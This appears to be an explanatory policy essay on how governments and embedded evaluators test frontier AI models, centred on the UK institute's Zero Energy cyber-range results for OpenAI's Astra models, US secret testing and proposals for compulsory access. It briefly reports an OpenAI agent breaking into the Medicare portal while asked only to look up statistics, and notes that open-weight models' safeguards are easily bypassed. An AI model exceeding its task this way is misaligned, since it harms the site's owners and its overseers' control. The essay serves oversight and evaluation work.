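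Britain's institute has tested open-weight models to measure how far they trail the best closed ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the gap in cyber capability had narrowed to between four and seven months, from six to ten months in the institute's 2025 tests. The open-weight models, which included DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, were much cheaper to run than the older closed models they matched, but users could easily bypass their safeguards.

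If that gap held, an open-weight model as good at hacking as the best closed model of November 2026 would appear between March and June 2027. The AI Security Institute warns against this kind of forecast because its analysis covered advances only up to February 2026, before closed models made a further jump. Still, the estimate suggests that testing a closed model gives officials in charge of defence some months' warning of what anyone may soon be able to download.

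### Britain's test of the Astra models

On 1 December 2026 the British institute published its results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest "cyber range" so far. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model attacks without human help. Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute and SpecterOps, a security firm, spent five months building and securing it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders of earlier ranges had deliberately left a way in, but they left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find one that nobody had planned.

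| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines used these figures, but the medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

Models have improved quickly since the spring. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range modelled on a small company with weak defences, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. Zero Energy is significantly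 harder than The Last Ones, although the institute can't say by how much. The institute had expected Zero Energy to remain challenging for some time, but two of the first models it tried solved it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that only about 5% of the time, so Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher. But because all 12 runs used the same network, the institute has good evidence that the model can reliably break into it and much less evidence about how many other networks it could break into.

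Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits on the finding. The test network, Zero Energy, had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or do real damage. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

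A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first getting into the network. This weakens the claim that the models can break in from outside. It affects the comparison between models less, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

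Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. The models had no internet access, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The institute describes its results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

The institute could not have run this test without OpenAI, which supplied GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and let the institute test all three models without their cyber safeguards. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety document for the model on 17 November. In four days, a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra could have finished only about two typical runs one after another, so the institute needed to run attempts in parallel. A slower form of attack might not have finished in that time.

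OpenAI told The Guardian that it released the model to the public with tighter safeguards than the version the institute had tested. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Zero Energy results can't be used to check those percentages, because the safeguards were off in those tests.

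OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest rating in its safety framework, and the institute's findings support that rating. An outside test would be more useful to a government if a developer had rated a dangerous model as harmless, but such a developer would also have more reason to refuse access.

### Secret testing in the United States

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a different arrangement for unreleased models, in which developers participate voluntarily. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that security agencies are to build a classified test of hacking ability. If a model crosses the classified threshold, the government asks a participating developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as firms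 that run critical infrastructure.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework, but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

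There are good reasons to keep the test secret, since publishing it could help attackers and let developers train their models to do well on it. But the order gives the director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside would catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the work. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The checks would take extra time and money, but the secrets would stay inside the government, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

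The order also ties the 30 days to a model's release, so they don't apply to models that developers use only internally, such as the experimental model that entered the Medicare portal.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Private organisations now have closer access to some developers than either government laboratory is known to have. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given access similar to an employee's to six staff of METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The company compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside banks. Barnett had also suggested resident inspectors, but ones who would work for governments.

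In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without the company's approval, but Anthropic may require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four assessors also publish independently, though the company may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A warning delayed until after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it.

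Redactions can hide important evidence. METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour and agreed on balance, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples redacted from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this, but readers could not judge for themselves how serious the hidden evidence was.

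These are private agreements, and they give no government an automatic right to the unredacted findings. To get them, a government would need the company's cooperation or a legal power such as a subpoena, which can be slow, as California's dispute with OpenAI shows. Lawmakers could instead require evaluators to send their unredacted findings to a government laboratory in confidence. This would have some precedent, since California already receives confidential summaries of developers' internal risk assessments.

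The evaluators also depend on the companies for access. An evaluator that publishes a damaging report may worry that the company won't invite it back. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports reduces this pressure, and a legal right of access would reduce it further.

### Proposals for compulsory access

China's regulator tests generative AI services before companies may offer them to the public, and the EU's AI Office can order companies to give it access to the systems it supervises. Neither body routinely places officials inside a company while it is developing a model.

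Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. It would also let the government block risky training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Executive Order 14409 does not cover a company's use of its own models. Amodei opposes a general pause in development.

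In September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly on tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for this but argues that a private firm should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A less careful company could have released the model despite the same scores. Compulsory testing would let officials see those scores, but they would also need the power to stop the release.

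According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry steering regulation for its own benefit. Large developers can afford compliance staff and long delays, while a new competitor might run out of money waiting for approval. Companies that already work with evaluators could also shape the tests their rivals have to pass.

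This objection is stronger against letting a government block training than against giving it access for testing. A government that can block training could badly damage a young company, and even an honest official might move slowly. Access for testing would burden the company much less. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 at the median price, and the British government, not OpenAI, paid for the five months of work on the range. Lawmakers could also ensure that an incumbent gains little from the rule by exempting small developers, having public laboratories design the tests and forbidding officials to share one company's results with another.

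Amodei's self-interest is still a reason for caution, since Anthropic could probably meet his rules more easily than most of its competitors. But a government can decide that it needs to test the most capable models without adopting the rest of his plan.

### Where a tested model is in use

Even compulsory testing would not tell a government where a model is running. The laboratory tests one copy of the model and never sees the customer list, while thousands of organisations may be using that model, some inside products with another name. The developer of a closed model knows who holds its accounts, although some of those customers resell access. An open-weight model may have no customer list, which is why Congress had to ask Airbnb and DoorDash which Chinese models they used.

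A test of ability also doesn't predict what a model will do in ordinary work. OpenAI had asked the agent that entered the Medicare portal to look up spending on medicines. A laboratory might have found beforehand that the model could break into a website, but officials still wouldn't have known that it would do so while looking up statistics, or whose website it would break into.

Governments can learn more from developers' access controls. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests, but only to approved security users, whom it monitors. OpenAI must therefore know who they are. A government worried about what the British institute found could ask for a list of these users, and would learn more about where this version is in use than it would from another run on Zero Energy.
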